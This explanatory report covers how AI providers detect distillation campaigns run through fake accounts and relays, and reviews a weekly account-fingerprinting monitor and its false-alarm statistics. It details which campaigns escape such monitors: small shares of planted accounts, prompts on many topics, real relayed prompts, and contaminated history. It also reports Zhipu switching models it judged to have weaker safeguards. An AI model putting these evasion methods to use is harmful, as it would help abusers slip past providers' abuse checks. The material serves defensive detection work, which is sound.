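According to Anthropic, Moonshot instead secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them the replies as if they came from its Kimi models. It also saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did the same with requests from some people who used its models through coding tools.

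The table shows how much the campaigns differed in the average load on each account.

| Campaign, according to Anthropic | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, one data pipeline | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, one relay | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

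Checks for high volume and repeated templates suit the Alibaba campaign. An account that sends 860 requests a day averages one every 100 seconds, day and night, which is far more than a person would type. Alibaba's software also added the same prompt to each request, so a provider could find the campaign by searching for that text.

A Jaccard threshold misses requests that share a short template when each also contains its own long payload, such as thousands of words of code. But once an analyst has isolated the template, a search for it can find the other requests, whichever accounts sent them.

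Neither check works on the Moonshot relay. Many ordinary users send more than six requests a day, so a volume threshold low enough to catch these accounts would flag a large share of the service's users. In Khilar's simulation, none of the planted accounts sent more requests than a typical user, and the relay shows that this can also be true of real campaigns.

The relayed prompts came from real customers with different jobs, who had no reason to share a template. They wrote in their own words and at their own pace, so as with other resold access, the requests probably would not show low session entropy or mechanical timing. The prompts might differ from Claude's usual traffic in language or subject, but so might those of any new group of customers.

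The account details are more promising. Most of the 5,380 accounts appeared to be in Singapore or Japan, yet some of the requests concerned surveillance cameras in Chengdu and the internal systems of a large Chinese state-owned company. A single mismatch between location and subject is weak evidence, since people travel and companies have foreign offices. But if thousands of accounts with similar sign-up details show the same mismatch, a reseller is a likely explanation.

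A relay may also split one conversation across several accounts. API software normally resends the earlier turns with each request, so the same long history would appear under each account, and hashes of its opening would match across accounts. Anthropic doesn't report whether this happened with Moonshot.

Xiaomi's campaign has features of both patterns. Anthropic found that the company saved its users' conversations with its own models and later sent them to Claude. Real people had again written the messages, but a program controlled the timing, much like the chat bots of 2007 that replayed human messages on a timer. Timing tests might therefore catch a replay that text tests would miss.

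Some distillation leaves no unusual requests in the logs. SenseTime's training data included Claude conversations bought from vendors. The vendors got them from apps and routing services that had saved their users' exchanges, so the requests in Anthropic's logs came from genuine users.

The proxy networks also make it harder to attribute requests to a developer. Alibaba first used a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through home internet addresses. After Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so links between accounts may identify a proxy service rather than the developer that hired it. The distinctive fixed prompt would have been a better way to tell which requests were Alibaba's.

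### Google's case, the US advisory and the replies

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts against Gemini. The prompts covered many kinds of tasks in languages other than English, apparently to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in those languages. A search for one narrow topic would probably have missed them. Google recognized the campaign in real time but has not explained which signals it used.

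Google also reports frequent extraction attempts by private companies and researchers worldwide, so a provider that looked only for Chinese connections would miss some of them. Fox News reported that OpenAI wrote to a congressional committee on the same day, February 12, alleging that DeepSeek employees had used third-party routing services to collect ChatGPT's answers.

In a joint advisory on industrial-scale distillation published on September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Anthropic's September report names all of these companies except StepFun, and also names Xiaomi and SenseTime.

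The agencies say the companies spread requests across developers' own APIs, cloud hosts and aggregators (services that offer many companies' models through one interface). Some aggregators automatically hide details about the user. The agencies advise American developers to look for unusual accounts, networks and behaviour, make answers less useful to suspected distillers, and share what they find.

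The advisory adds the government's authority but is not fully independent confirmation. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies rely on industry disclosures for the scale of proxy networks and give no direct evidence for their statement that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The agencies also write that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025.

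Chinese officials reject the accusations. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, called them a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, China's Ministry of Commerce replied on September 9 that the claims had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique.

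Anthropic and the agencies agree that distillation can be legitimate. They object to the fake accounts and to training on the answers without permission, but outsiders cannot check the records behind these accusations. Anthropic also has an interest in how people read the evidence, because it competes with the accused companies and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for limiting chip exports to China. The exact figures and the detail about methods make it very likely that the traffic was real. It is harder for outsiders to establish which company ordered it and how much it helped that company's models.

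### Free-riding on other companies' services

Relays also let people use models without paying for them. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, studied public software that turns the free access a company offers on its website or app into an API for other programs. They found 513 of these projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and traced 1,588 routes from them to 64 model services. About 93% of the projects dated from 2026.

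DeepSeek's website was the most common source, with 105 projects, followed by Gemini's with 86. Relays are therefore a problem for DeepSeek, which has itself been accused of using them to copy other companies' models.

Many people can share one account in such a system. The operator signs in to the service, gives each user a separate key, and forwards all their requests under the operator's account, so the provider's log records a single customer. On 304 of the routes (19.1%), the software could also choose among several accounts. One project uses the first account with free allowance left. In a log, this would look like a series of accounts, each reaching its limit shortly before the next becomes busy.

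Half of the routes rebuild the earlier conversation inside a new prompt. A consumer website's log would then show long prompts containing both sides of a conversation, which users don't normally need to send because the site keeps the history. People also paste in transcripts, but seldom in exactly the same layout every time.

Topic is a much stronger clue on a service with a narrow purpose. Hou and colleagues mention software that connected programming tools to the customer-support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle. A request to debug code stands out there, but it is one of the most common requests on a general chatbot.

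Hou and colleagues examined code rather than logs, so they could tell what the software can do but not how much traffic it sends. Most of the projects attracted little interest, and the median one had a single GitHub star. They also cite a figure for a related abuse from the payments company Stripe, which suspected that 7.4% of customer sign-ups at AI companies involved one person abusing several accounts.

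Even a correct detection may not establish a violation. Of the 62 services whose terms were available, 58 prohibited at least one of the practices involved, but only 35 restricted multiple accounts or repeated claims of free allowances. A provider whose terms don't mention multiple accounts may need evidence that the owner used them to get around a limit or resell access.

### Volume, timing and topic

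High volume is easy to measure but is weak evidence by itself. The US agencies recommend comparing a customer's usage with its type of subscription and watching for new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately. Most people try a service out before relying on it, whereas someone who creates an account for a campaign already has work to run. However, a company that has just moved a finished product from another provider can show the same pattern.

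Heavy use of a personal subscription is similarly ambiguous. SecureWorld reports that the agencies accuse StepFun of dividing work among a pool of employees' accounts. One programmer running several coding agents could produce the same volume on a single account. At about nine model calls per task, roughly a hundred tasks a day would match the Alibaba accounts' 860 daily requests.

Timing is most useful for comparing accounts. Anthropic thought DeepSeek's synchronized traffic came from load balancing, in which a program divides one queue of requests among many accounts. The accounts become busy together when the queue fills and go quiet together when it empties.

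Unrelated customers can also send requests at the same times, because many schedule jobs for midnight or the start of the hour, and their programs may all retry after an outage. Shared schedules and outages are less likely to explain repeated matches at odd times. CyberInsider reports that the agencies also list round-the-clock automated activity as a warning sign, though that is normal for any business with customers in several time zones.

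Many queries on one topic can show that someone is collecting data on one skill. According to SecureWorld, the agencies describe thousands to millions of such queries. But the skills most worth copying tend to be those that customers pay for, so an unusual amount of coding is poor evidence of distillation. Grading tasks are ambiguous too. DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a list of criteria, which could help train a model, but companies also use such scores to test their own chatbots.

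A rarer task is more informative. Anthropic found DeepSeek accounts requesting versions of politically sensitive questions that Chinese censors would accept. Far fewer customers have a reason to want thousands of these. A publisher or a censorship researcher might, so the reviewer would still have to check who owned the accounts.

### Payments, networks and a change of model

Shared payment methods and networks are the most direct evidence that accounts belong together, but a company may pay for fifty employees with one card, and a university may send thousands of students through one internet address. One account may also appear at many addresses because its owner shares it or because a legitimate customer's software runs on cloud servers whose addresses change. A combination of signals, such as the same card, similar registration details and the same rare prompt, is less likely to occur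 by chance than any one of them.

A lack of shared metadata is weak evidence that accounts are independent. Home internet proxies make one operator look like many households, and virtual cards give each account its own card number. Stolen API keys make the investigator's job even harder, because the payment details belong to the victim. When metadata doesn't link the accounts, investigators have to compare their prompts.

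Attackers may also spread a campaign over several providers, each of which sees only a fraction of it. Anthropic therefore shares technical indicators with other developers and cloud companies. According to ASIS International, the White House plans to give American AI companies information about foreign distillation attempts.

A rapid switch to a new model can connect accounts that otherwise have little in common. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This suggests someone was watching for releases and could switch many accounts at once.

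Anthropic hasn't published how quickly its other customers switched, so the figure is hard to interpret. Suppose 10% of ordinary accounts move to a new model on its first day. Among 200 accounts acting independently, about 20 would move. If 100 moved instead, the accounts would almost certainly have something in common, but it could be a popular app that always selects the newest model.

Campaigns sometimes switch to an older model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to collect cybersecurity answers from Claude Fable, then moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. A legitimate security company might make the same switch because Fable refused its routine work or because the older model was cheaper.

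## Finding accounts that act together

When payment and network details don't link accounts to each other, a provider can still compare their prompts. Khilar built a monitor for this and tested it by planting simulated distillation campaigns in WildChat. The monitor caught most campaigns that collected answers on one subject, as long as the planted accounts were a large share of those monitored. When they made up 2.5% or less, no version of the monitor was usable.

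The main difficulty is benign coordination, because every week some groups of ordinary users send similar requests. A monitor can pick out an abusive campaign only when the campaign looks more unusual than all of those groups.

### Lockstep on social networks

Social networks have searched for coordinated accounts for much longer than AI companies have. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu et al., 2013) describes a system Facebook used against fake Likes. The system looks for lockstep behaviour, in which at least n users like the same m pages and the Likes for each page fall within a short time window.

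This rule limits how fast a group can act, however many accounts it has. For example, if the limits were 20 users, five pages and one week, a group of 1,000 accounts that had already promoted several pages could add only about three Likes a day to each new page. Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly chosen clusters and found deceit behind all of them. In 13 of the clusters, the cause was a malicious browser extension, so many of the accounts probably belonged to real people who had never chosen to like the pages.

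Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, extended the idea to logins, photo uploads, app installations and Instagram follows. Their system, SynchroTrap, counts two actions as matching if they share a target or an IP address and happen at about the same time. It then groups accounts whose actions have a high Jaccard similarity. In August 2013 it found more than two million accounts in 1,156 campaigns, and over 99% of the accounts that staff sampled were malicious. SynchroTrap discards clusters of fewer than 200 accounts to avoid false alarms, so it would miss a 50-account campaign like Khilar's.

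These systems work well because each Like is tied to a specific page. Unconnected people seldom like the same set of pages at the same times, so a match is strong evidence that accounts are acting together. Two prompts rarely match so exactly unless they share a template, and Khilar assumes that links such as a shared IP address are missing.

Khilar tried one lockstep method, Fraudar, using 100 topics in place of pages. Hooi, Shin and colleagues designed Fraudar, in *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage*, to find unusually dense groups even when fraudsters add ordinary activity as cover. In Twitter data with 1.47 billion follower links, it found a group of more than 4,000 accounts, most of which had posted tweets showing that they used services that sell followers. On Khilar's planted campaigns, it caught at most 1%.

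*Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (2017) reports that lockstep detectors also missed accounts run by some businesses that sold Facebook Likes, because those accounts did not act in step. A classifier that examined what the accounts posted was much more successful.

### A fingerprint for each account

Khilar's monitor runs once a week. It first reduces each account's queries to a fingerprint, a list of numbers that reflects which topics recur in those queries.

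An embedding model turns each query into a vector **x**. The monitor takes the dot product of **x** with a random vector **ω** and treats the result as the angle of an arrow of length 1. Queries on similar topics get similar angles. Adding the arrows for all of an account's queries gives one entry in its fingerprint:

ρ_a(**ω**) = Σ_q e^(−i **ω**·**x**_q)

Here a is the account, q runs over its queries, and the exponential represents an arrow at a given angle. If an account sends four queries and all four arrows point the same way, their sum has length 4. If the arrows point north, east, south and west, they cancel and the sum is 0. Unrelated topics can get the same angle by chance, so the monitor repeats the calculation with 300 random vectors.

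Some topics are always popular, and returning to them is not suspicious. The monitor therefore subtracts the fingerprint that the account would have on average if its queries were typical of the past four weeks. It then rescales the difference so that accounts with many queries do not stand out merely for being busy:

**y**_a = **Σ**^(−1/2) (**ρ**_a − n_a **μ**) / √n_a

Here n_a is the account's number of queries, and **μ** is the average contribution of one query in the past four weeks. **Σ** is the covariance matrix of those contributions, which corrects for their usual spread in each direction, as in Mahalanobis distance. Dividing by √n_a corrects for random differences, which grow with the square root of the number of queries. For example, the total for 100 ordinary queries typically differs from its expected value by twice as much as the total for 25, so the two differences are divided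 by 10 and 5.

### How the monitor picks out a group

The monitor puts the adjusted fingerprints into a table **Y**, with one row per account, and takes the dot product of every pair of rows. The result is large when two accounts differ from last month's traffic in the same way, and close to 0 when their differences are unrelated. In matrix notation, the table of all these comparisons is

**C** = **YY**ᵀ / r

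where r is the number of entries in each row. The entry in row a and column b compares accounts a and b, and the entries on the diagonal compare each account with itself.

The monitor then gives every account a weight, choosing the weights so that accounts that strongly resemble one another get the most. This list of weights is the top eigenvector of **C**. It is the **v** that makes the following sum as large as possible while its squared entries add up to 1:

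Σ_{a,b} v_a v_b C_ab

The smallest set of accounts that carries half the weight becomes the candidate group.

A weakness of this method is that one person with a narrow interest can produce a very large diagonal entry. Suppose fingerprints had only two entries. A student who asks only about chemistry has (0, 6), and three planted accounts that collect math answers each have (2, 0). Before the division by r, putting all the weight on the student gives a sum of 36, and spreading it evenly over the planted accounts gives 12. The monitor would pick the student, who is not coordinating with anyone.

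Khilar's improved version removes each account's comparison with itself and scales every fingerprint to the same length, a step known as hollowing. It also subtracts the average fingerprint first, which takes out any change that affected all users that week:

**R** = **Δ**^(−1/2) (**ỸỸ**ᵀ − **Δ**) **Δ**^(−1/2)

**Ỹ** is the table after the subtraction, and **Δ** is a diagonal matrix that holds each row's squared length. The formula produces a table of cosine similarities between accounts, with zeros on the diagonal. With this formula, but without subtracting the average, the student in the example now scores 0 and the three planted accounts each score 2.

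### Scoring the group against past weeks

The monitor always finds a candidate group, so it has to decide whether the group is unusual enough for an alarm. Khilar's score compares how tightly the group's queries bunch together at two scales:

T(G) = ln S₄(G) − ln S₀.₅(G)

S₄ measures concentration on a broad topic and S₀.₅ measures concentration on near-copies. Both are about 1 for independent ordinary queries. A group that asks many different algebra questions might have S₄ = 30 and S₀.₅ = 1, for a score of ln(30/1) ≈ 3.4. Students who paste the same algebra worksheet might have S₄ = 30 and S₀.₅ = 10, for a score of ln(30/10) ≈ 1.1.

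The score's advantage is that it is a ratio within one group, so changes in the number of users or the general mix of topics mostly cancel out. A threshold set on past weeks therefore remains valid for longer. Khilar expected the score to work because distillation datasets contain few duplicates, but this explanation was wrong, since adding exact repeats to a campaign lowered the detection rate only from 79% to 73%.

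To set the threshold, the monitor calculates the same score for samples of accounts from whole past weeks. Taking 40 samples from each of eight weeks gives 320 past scores, about three of which are above a threshold at the 99th percentile. The hollowed version uses all earlier weeks. In both cases, the monitor compares each past week with the four weeks before it, as it does with the current week.

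Keeping the weeks whole matters because it preserves the classes, trends and company scripts in ordinary traffic. Many statistical methods would instead shuffle the data to see what chance alone produces. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, do this for social networks. They keep each account's level of activity and each item's popularity but reassign at random who shared what. For each pair of accounts they calculate

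p = (1 + β) / (1 + B)

where B is 100,000 random comparisons and β is the number that came out at least as similar as the real pair. In data on a Cuban influence operation, two pairs of accounts had hashtag similarities of about 0.74. The less active pair had a p below 0.01, while the more active pair had a p above 0.9, because people who post a great deal share many popular hashtags anyway.

Shuffling corrects for popularity and activity, but it also breaks up harmless groups, so any real coordination looks suspicious, whether or not it is harmful. This is less of a problem for Silva and colleagues, who use their scores only to rank accounts, not as probabilities. The best version of their method had an average AUROC of about 0.75 over nine influence operations. It ranked the accounts perfectly in one Venezuelan operation and did worse than chance in an Iranian operation.

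An alarm needs a threshold with a known false-positive rate, and shuffling can produce thresholds that raise far too many false alarms. When Khilar simulated users with strong benign groups, thresholds based on resampling individual accounts gave one detector a false-alarm rate of 31% and another a rate of 100%. Resampling whole periods brought the rate down to 0.6%. On real traffic, thresholds that Khilar set on early weeks and never updated raised alarms in 12% of later normal weeks, when the target was 1%.

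### Why ordinary groups set the limit

For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor's threshold has to be the score that the week's most distinctive ordinary group exceeds in only 1% of weeks over many years. The monitor detects a campaign if the campaign's accounts score higher than that. Khilar calls this threshold the benign-coordination barrier, and a provider can measure it without having seen a campaign.

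In one simulation with users of an image classifier, a single tight cluster of ten ordinary accounts was enough to hide the attacks completely from tests of this kind. Measured on the same scale as S, the concentration of queries was 83 to 159 for the cluster and 26 to 30 for the attacks.

Some campaigns may behave exactly like a group of ordinary users, and Khilar shows how far this limits any possible test. Let α be the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, and let π be the share of normal weeks in which a matching ordinary group appears. Then

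detection rate ≤ α / π

Suppose α is 1% and π is 10%. In 1,000 normal weeks, the provider accepts at most 10 alarms, and the matching group appears in 100 of the weeks. Even if all 10 alarms fall in those 100 weeks, the test raises an alarm in only 10% of them. It can't raise alarms more often for a campaign that looks the same, so its detection rate is at most 10%. If a matching group appears every week, the limit falls to 1%, which is no better than raising alarms at random. If it appears in fewer than 1% of weeks, the formula sets no limit.

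The result assumes that the queries match in every statistical respect and are independent of the rest of the week's traffic. A provider can get past the limit only by finding a feature that differs between campaigns and ordinary groups, such as payment details or timing.

When there is a small difference, patience helps. If weekly scores are independent and the campaign continues, the best possible test needs on average about

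ln(1/α) / D

weeks, where D measures how much evidence an average week provides. With α at 1%, ln(1/α) is about 4.6. A campaign with a D of 0.5 would take about nine weeks to detect, and one with a D of 0.1 would take 46. The practical version of this test limits how much one week can count, to about 2.24 on the same scale with 320 past scores. Two weeks give at most 4.48, just short of 4.6, so even the most obvious campaign takes three weeks to detect. By then, a campaign of the size Khilar simulated would have collected nearly 5,000 answers.

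### Results on WildChat

Khilar replaced 50 ordinary accounts with planted ones that together sent about 1,640 queries a week, or 33 each. The monitor then scored each sample with and without the campaign, and a detection generally counted only if the alarm went off with the campaign and not without it. The table shows results for the 24 weeks that Khilar used to develop the monitor, with thresholds meant to give a 1% false-alarm rate. The group test here is the version without hollowing.

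| What the planted accounts sent | Group test | Test of all traffic together | MMD | Test of single accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated math problems | 93% | 71% | 60% | At most 1% |
| Generated coding tasks | 62% | 46% | 32% | 0% |
| Generated instructions on many subjects | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Real prompts on one narrow topic | 12% | 4% | 27% | 0% |
| Random real prompts | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
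| False alarms | 0.7% | 4.1% | 11.6% | 5.3% |

The group test relies on a campaign's accounts asking about some subject more often than ordinary users do. It missed campaigns that covered many subjects and nearly all campaigns built from real prompts.

MMD's false-alarm rate is much higher than the 0.3% that Liu and colleagues measured, even though Khilar aimed for a lower rate (1%) than they did (5%). Their normal windows came from the same datasets as their reference traffic, whereas WildChat's users and topics changed from week to week. MMD still detected 58% of the math campaigns, compared with 80% for the group test, when Khilar chose thresholds with hindsight so that every test had a false-alarm rate of 1%. A provider has no such hindsight, so the group test's advantage is larger in practice because its threshold is stable.

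Khilar had repeatedly adjusted the monitor after seeing results on the same 24 weeks, so those results are too optimistic. For a fairer test, Khilar fixed every setting and ran the monitor once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024. The next table compares three versions. The third scores up to 20 candidate groups from the hollowed table and keeps the highest score, in case an ordinary group ranks first.

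| Traffic in the 17 later weeks | No hollowing | Hollowing | Hollowing, up to 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Generated math problems | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Math problems mixed half and half with ordinary prompts | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Random real prompts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate math benchmark run from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Legitimate math benchmark run from three accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

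The versions caught 86% to 100% of the plain math campaigns, and false alarms were about twice as common as intended. Hollowing helps with mixed campaigns because ordinary prompts shorten an account's fingerprint without changing its direction much. It caught 89% of mixed campaigns when the test used another embedding model and 96% when the test included every active account in the week.

The false-alarm rates are less certain than they look because samples from the same week share many users and so are not independent. Khilar found no false alarms for the hollowed version in 960 samples from the 24 development weeks, but with so few weeks the true rate could be as high as 12%. Khilar wrote down 184 predictions before running the experiments and published the outcomes, including the 74 that failed.

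### What hidden campaigns gained

Some campaigns escaped every version of the monitor, so Khilar tested how useful their data would be for training a model. Training a small model on 3,000 answers from the plain math campaign raised its score on a school-math benchmark by 10.4 percentage points. Training on answers from the most useful campaign that escaped detection raised the score by 4.4 points, or 42% as much.

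This suggests that hiding sets a campaign back considerably, but the evidence is limited. The 4.4 points amount to about 18 more correct answers out of 400, all from one small model. Another model, which could already solve many of the problems, gained 9.8 points from only 100 math queries and nothing more from 900. It probably learned only how to format its answers. A campaign that needs so few queries would probably escape any monitor of this kind.

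### Too few planted accounts

A large provider has far more accounts than WildChat, so Khilar also tested larger populations. When planted accounts made up 0.4% to 2.5% of the total, no detector had both a useful detection rate and an acceptable false-alarm rate.

The first difficulty is picking the right accounts. In one experiment, Khilar kept the campaign the same and added more and more ordinary accounts from other weeks. With thresholds set in hindsight, the version without hollowing caught every campaign when planted accounts were 20% of the total and none when they were 0.5%. The planted accounts exceeded the threshold every time they were scored as a group, so the monitor failed because it picked other accounts as its candidate group.

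Scoring up to 20 groups found 93% to 100% of plain campaigns among as many as 10,000 accounts. That result also depended on thresholds chosen in hindsight. With thresholds that a provider could set, the false-alarm rate was at best 5%. The task was probably also too easy, because the populations mixed accounts from different weeks, which don't share the same deadlines and trends.

Dividing the accounts into smaller batches doesn't help, because it also spreads a campaign's accounts across batches. Khilar tried batches that each contained one planted account, and every detector failed in all 352 tests.

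Comparing queries is much more useful when metadata has already linked some of the accounts. Khilar started with 30% of a campaign's accounts and added the 50 accounts whose fingerprints were most similar to theirs. This recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign in populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts, although Khilar again chose the thresholds in hindsight and knew how many accounts to look for. An investigator who finds 15 accounts from a 50-account campaign on one stolen card might use the method to search for the other 35.

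### Benchmarks, parliaments and other lawful groups

The monitor detects groups of accounts that share an unusual subject, whatever the reason, so a company that runs a math benchmark from ten accounts looks the same as a distiller. Tests on many subjects caused far fewer alarms. During the development weeks, runs of MMLU, a benchmark that covers dozens of academic fields, set off the monitor only 2% to 7% of the time.

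Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, trained a classifier on how Twitter accounts coordinated from day to day, using data from ten state-linked campaigns and four legitimate communities, including members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament. When the training data included earlier activity from the same groups, the classifier's precision was 98.5%. On new campaigns and communities, precision fell to 60.2%, although the classifier detected 87.7% of campaign activity.

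Vargas and colleagues examined the ten days on which the classifier most often mistook a legitimate community for a campaign. Three coincided with public events: the 2019 State of the Union address, the declaration of a national emergency that February, and Remembrance Sunday in the UK. On those days, politicians posted about the same thing at the same time, much as students do when they share an assignment.

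*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) treats coordination, inauthenticity and harm as three separate properties. For example, activists may coordinate openly under their own names, and a single fake account may do harm on its own. Methods for finding coordination have worked well, but attempts to tell authentic from inauthentic coordination have had limited success.

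The amount of benign coordination also changes over time. Khilar measured it by dividing the top eigenvalue of the hollowed table, which shows how strongly its most coherent accounts agree, by the value after shuffling queries among accounts. Shuffling is useful here because the aim is to measure coordination rather than to set a threshold that tolerates it. The ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks, so users were barely more coordinated than chance. It was 2.22 in the later weeks, which may be why the version without hollowing stopped catching mixed campaigns. Khilar recommends that providers calculate this ratio on their own logs before relying on such a monitor.

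### Corrupted history and relays

If a campaign was already active in the past weeks that the monitor uses to set its threshold, the monitor sets it too high, much as a campaign can contaminate the reference traffic for MMD. When Khilar simulated this on the 17 later weeks, the detection rate fell from 98% to 32% for the hollowed version and from 89% to 0% for the version with up to 20 groups.

A long history gives little protection because the threshold depends only on the highest past scores. With 1,000 past scores and a false-alarm target of 1%, those are the top ten or so, and about a dozen contaminated scores can replace them. Khilar advises providers to keep a fixed copy of older reference data and thresholds beside the regularly updated ones and check how far the two drift apart. In the development weeks, a fixed reference raised the detection rate for such campaigns from 12% to 44%,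 but false alarms rose to 5.2%.

This kind of monitor may be unable to detect relays. If a relay forwards real customers' requests and its accounts look like those of ordinary users, a matching group of ordinary accounts appears in every normal week. By Khilar's formula, no test of queries could then detect the relay more often than it raises false alarms. Real relays may match less closely, because one account might mix several people's conversations or the relay might forward only the most valuable requests. Khilar did not simulate relays, so nobody knows whether such differences would be large enough to detect.

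### Randomised throttling

A provider can also learn about a suspicious group by changing how it treats the group. Khilar proposes slowing down the flagged accounts during randomly chosen weeks and watching a second set of accounts with similar queries. If the second set becomes busier whenever the provider slows down the first, someone may be moving work between them.

The provider chooses the schedule at random, so ordinary changes in traffic should not follow it except by chance. To calculate how likely such a coincidence is, the provider compares the real schedule with all the others it could have drawn:

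p = (number of possible schedules with an effect at least as large) / (number of possible schedules)

With 12 weeks, each either slowed or normal, there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible schedules, or 4,094 without the two in which every week is the same. If no other schedule matches the changes in traffic as well as the real one, p is 1/4,094, or about 0.0002. The calculation doesn't use a threshold set from past weeks, so contaminated data from those weeks can't bias it.

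In Khilar's simulations, the test gave one false alarm at the 1% level in 120 runs where the two sets of accounts had no link. When the flagged group held about half of the planted accounts, the test detected every campaign that moved its work to the other planted accounts. Campaigns that didn't move their work lost 40% of their output. In the largest population, the flagged group already contained all 50 planted accounts, so none were left to take over the work.

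The test shows that two sets of accounts share work, but legitimate teams also share work across accounts. Many companies' software switches to another account when one becomes slow, and a simulated team whose software did this set off the test in 82% to 98% of runs. The experiment also takes 12 weeks and worsens service for any innocent customers in the flagged group. At the precision Khilar measured in populations of 5,000 to 7,552, the provider would slow down about 16 to 42 legitimate accounts for each campaign it detected.

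## False alarms, thresholds and what happens to flagged accounts

Because abusive accounts are rare, even an accurate detector can flag far more legitimate accounts than abusive ones. A provider might accept slowing down a few dozen innocent accounts to disrupt one abuse campaign, but banning them would be much harder to justify. The provider therefore has to decide how much evidence each response requires and how users banned by mistake can get their accounts back.

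Outsiders can learn little from published figures about how often providers make mistakes. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans on appeal, but these figures don't show how many of the other bans were wrong. OpenAI has admitted to several wrongful suspensions and restrictions.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1,000 of a million accounts are abusive, and a detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 900 abusive accounts and 9,990 legitimate ones, so its precision is only 8%. In general,

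precision = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

Here π is the abusive share of all accounts, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. Raising the detection rate to 100% would increase precision to only 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would leave 999 false alarms and increase precision to 47%.

A second check can also help. If it keeps 95% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, 855 abusive and about 500 legitimate accounts remain flagged, and precision rises to 63%. But the two checks together miss 145 abusive accounts, compared with 100 for the first check alone.

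This calculation fails if both checks make mistakes on the same accounts. Suppose 2,000 of the 9,990 false alarms come from security students, and the second check is a language model that reads the same prompts about malware. If it keeps 80% of the students and 5% of the other false alarms flagged, about 2,000 legitimate accounts remain and precision is only 30%. If it keeps every false alarm, precision falls slightly below the original 8%, because it still discards some abusers.

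A provider therefore has to measure the second check's error rate on accounts that the first check flagged. A 5% error rate on ordinary accounts is a poor predictor of the rate on accounts that already look suspicious. The second check is also more useful if it relies on evidence that the first does not, such as payment records.

### Testing the same account every week

A 1% false-positive rate also becomes less acceptable when a provider repeats the test. If a legitimate account's results are independent from week to week, its chance of at least one false alarm in 16 weeks is

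1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15%

That would be about 148,000 of the 999,000 legitimate accounts. After a year, the chance is 41%. Running many detectors at once has the same effect. Ten independent tests, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, give almost a 10% chance of a false alarm in a single week.

To keep a legitimate account's chance of a false alarm over 16 weeks at 1%, the provider would need a weekly false-alarm rate of about 0.06%. It could instead wait for two alarms before acting, which would wrongly affect about 1.1% of legitimate accounts over 16 weeks and give abusers more time.

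False alarms on the same account are rarely independent, because people keep the habits that caused the first one. In the extreme case, the same 9,990 accounts set off the detector every week. Far fewer people are affected than if the errors were independent, but each has 16 alarms and looks like a persistent offender, so waiting for a second alarm before acting doesn't protect them.

Heavy users face a similar problem when a provider counts violations. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of requests, someone who sends 200 a month will usually have no false flags, while a developer whose coding agent sends 20,000 will have about 20. OpenAI's EU transparency report for 2024 describes an automated system that tracks each account's violations, sends warnings and may close accounts after repeated misuse. According to the report, people typically review the individual violations that can lead to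 closure, which should remove some false flags.

### Combining weak signals

Several weak signals can together provide strong evidence. For each signal, a provider can calculate a likelihood ratio L, which is the share of abusive accounts that show the signal divided by the share of legitimate accounts that do. If the signals are independent within each group, then

odds of abuse = prior odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × L_k

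With 1,000 abusive accounts in a million, the prior odds of abuse are 1 to 999. Suppose an account reaches its maximum usage on its first day (L = 20), shares a payment card with a banned account (L = 15) and sends a prompt that matches a known template (L = 10). The ratios multiply to 3,000, which raises the odds to about 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Any one of these signals alone would leave the probability at 2% or less.

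Signals can share a cause, and counting them separately then overstates the probability of abuse. A company might open twenty accounts on one day, pay for them with one card and run the same script on each. If one has already been banned by mistake, the others may show all three signals for the same harmless reason. Treating the three signals as one, with a ratio of 20, gives a probability of abuse of only 2%.

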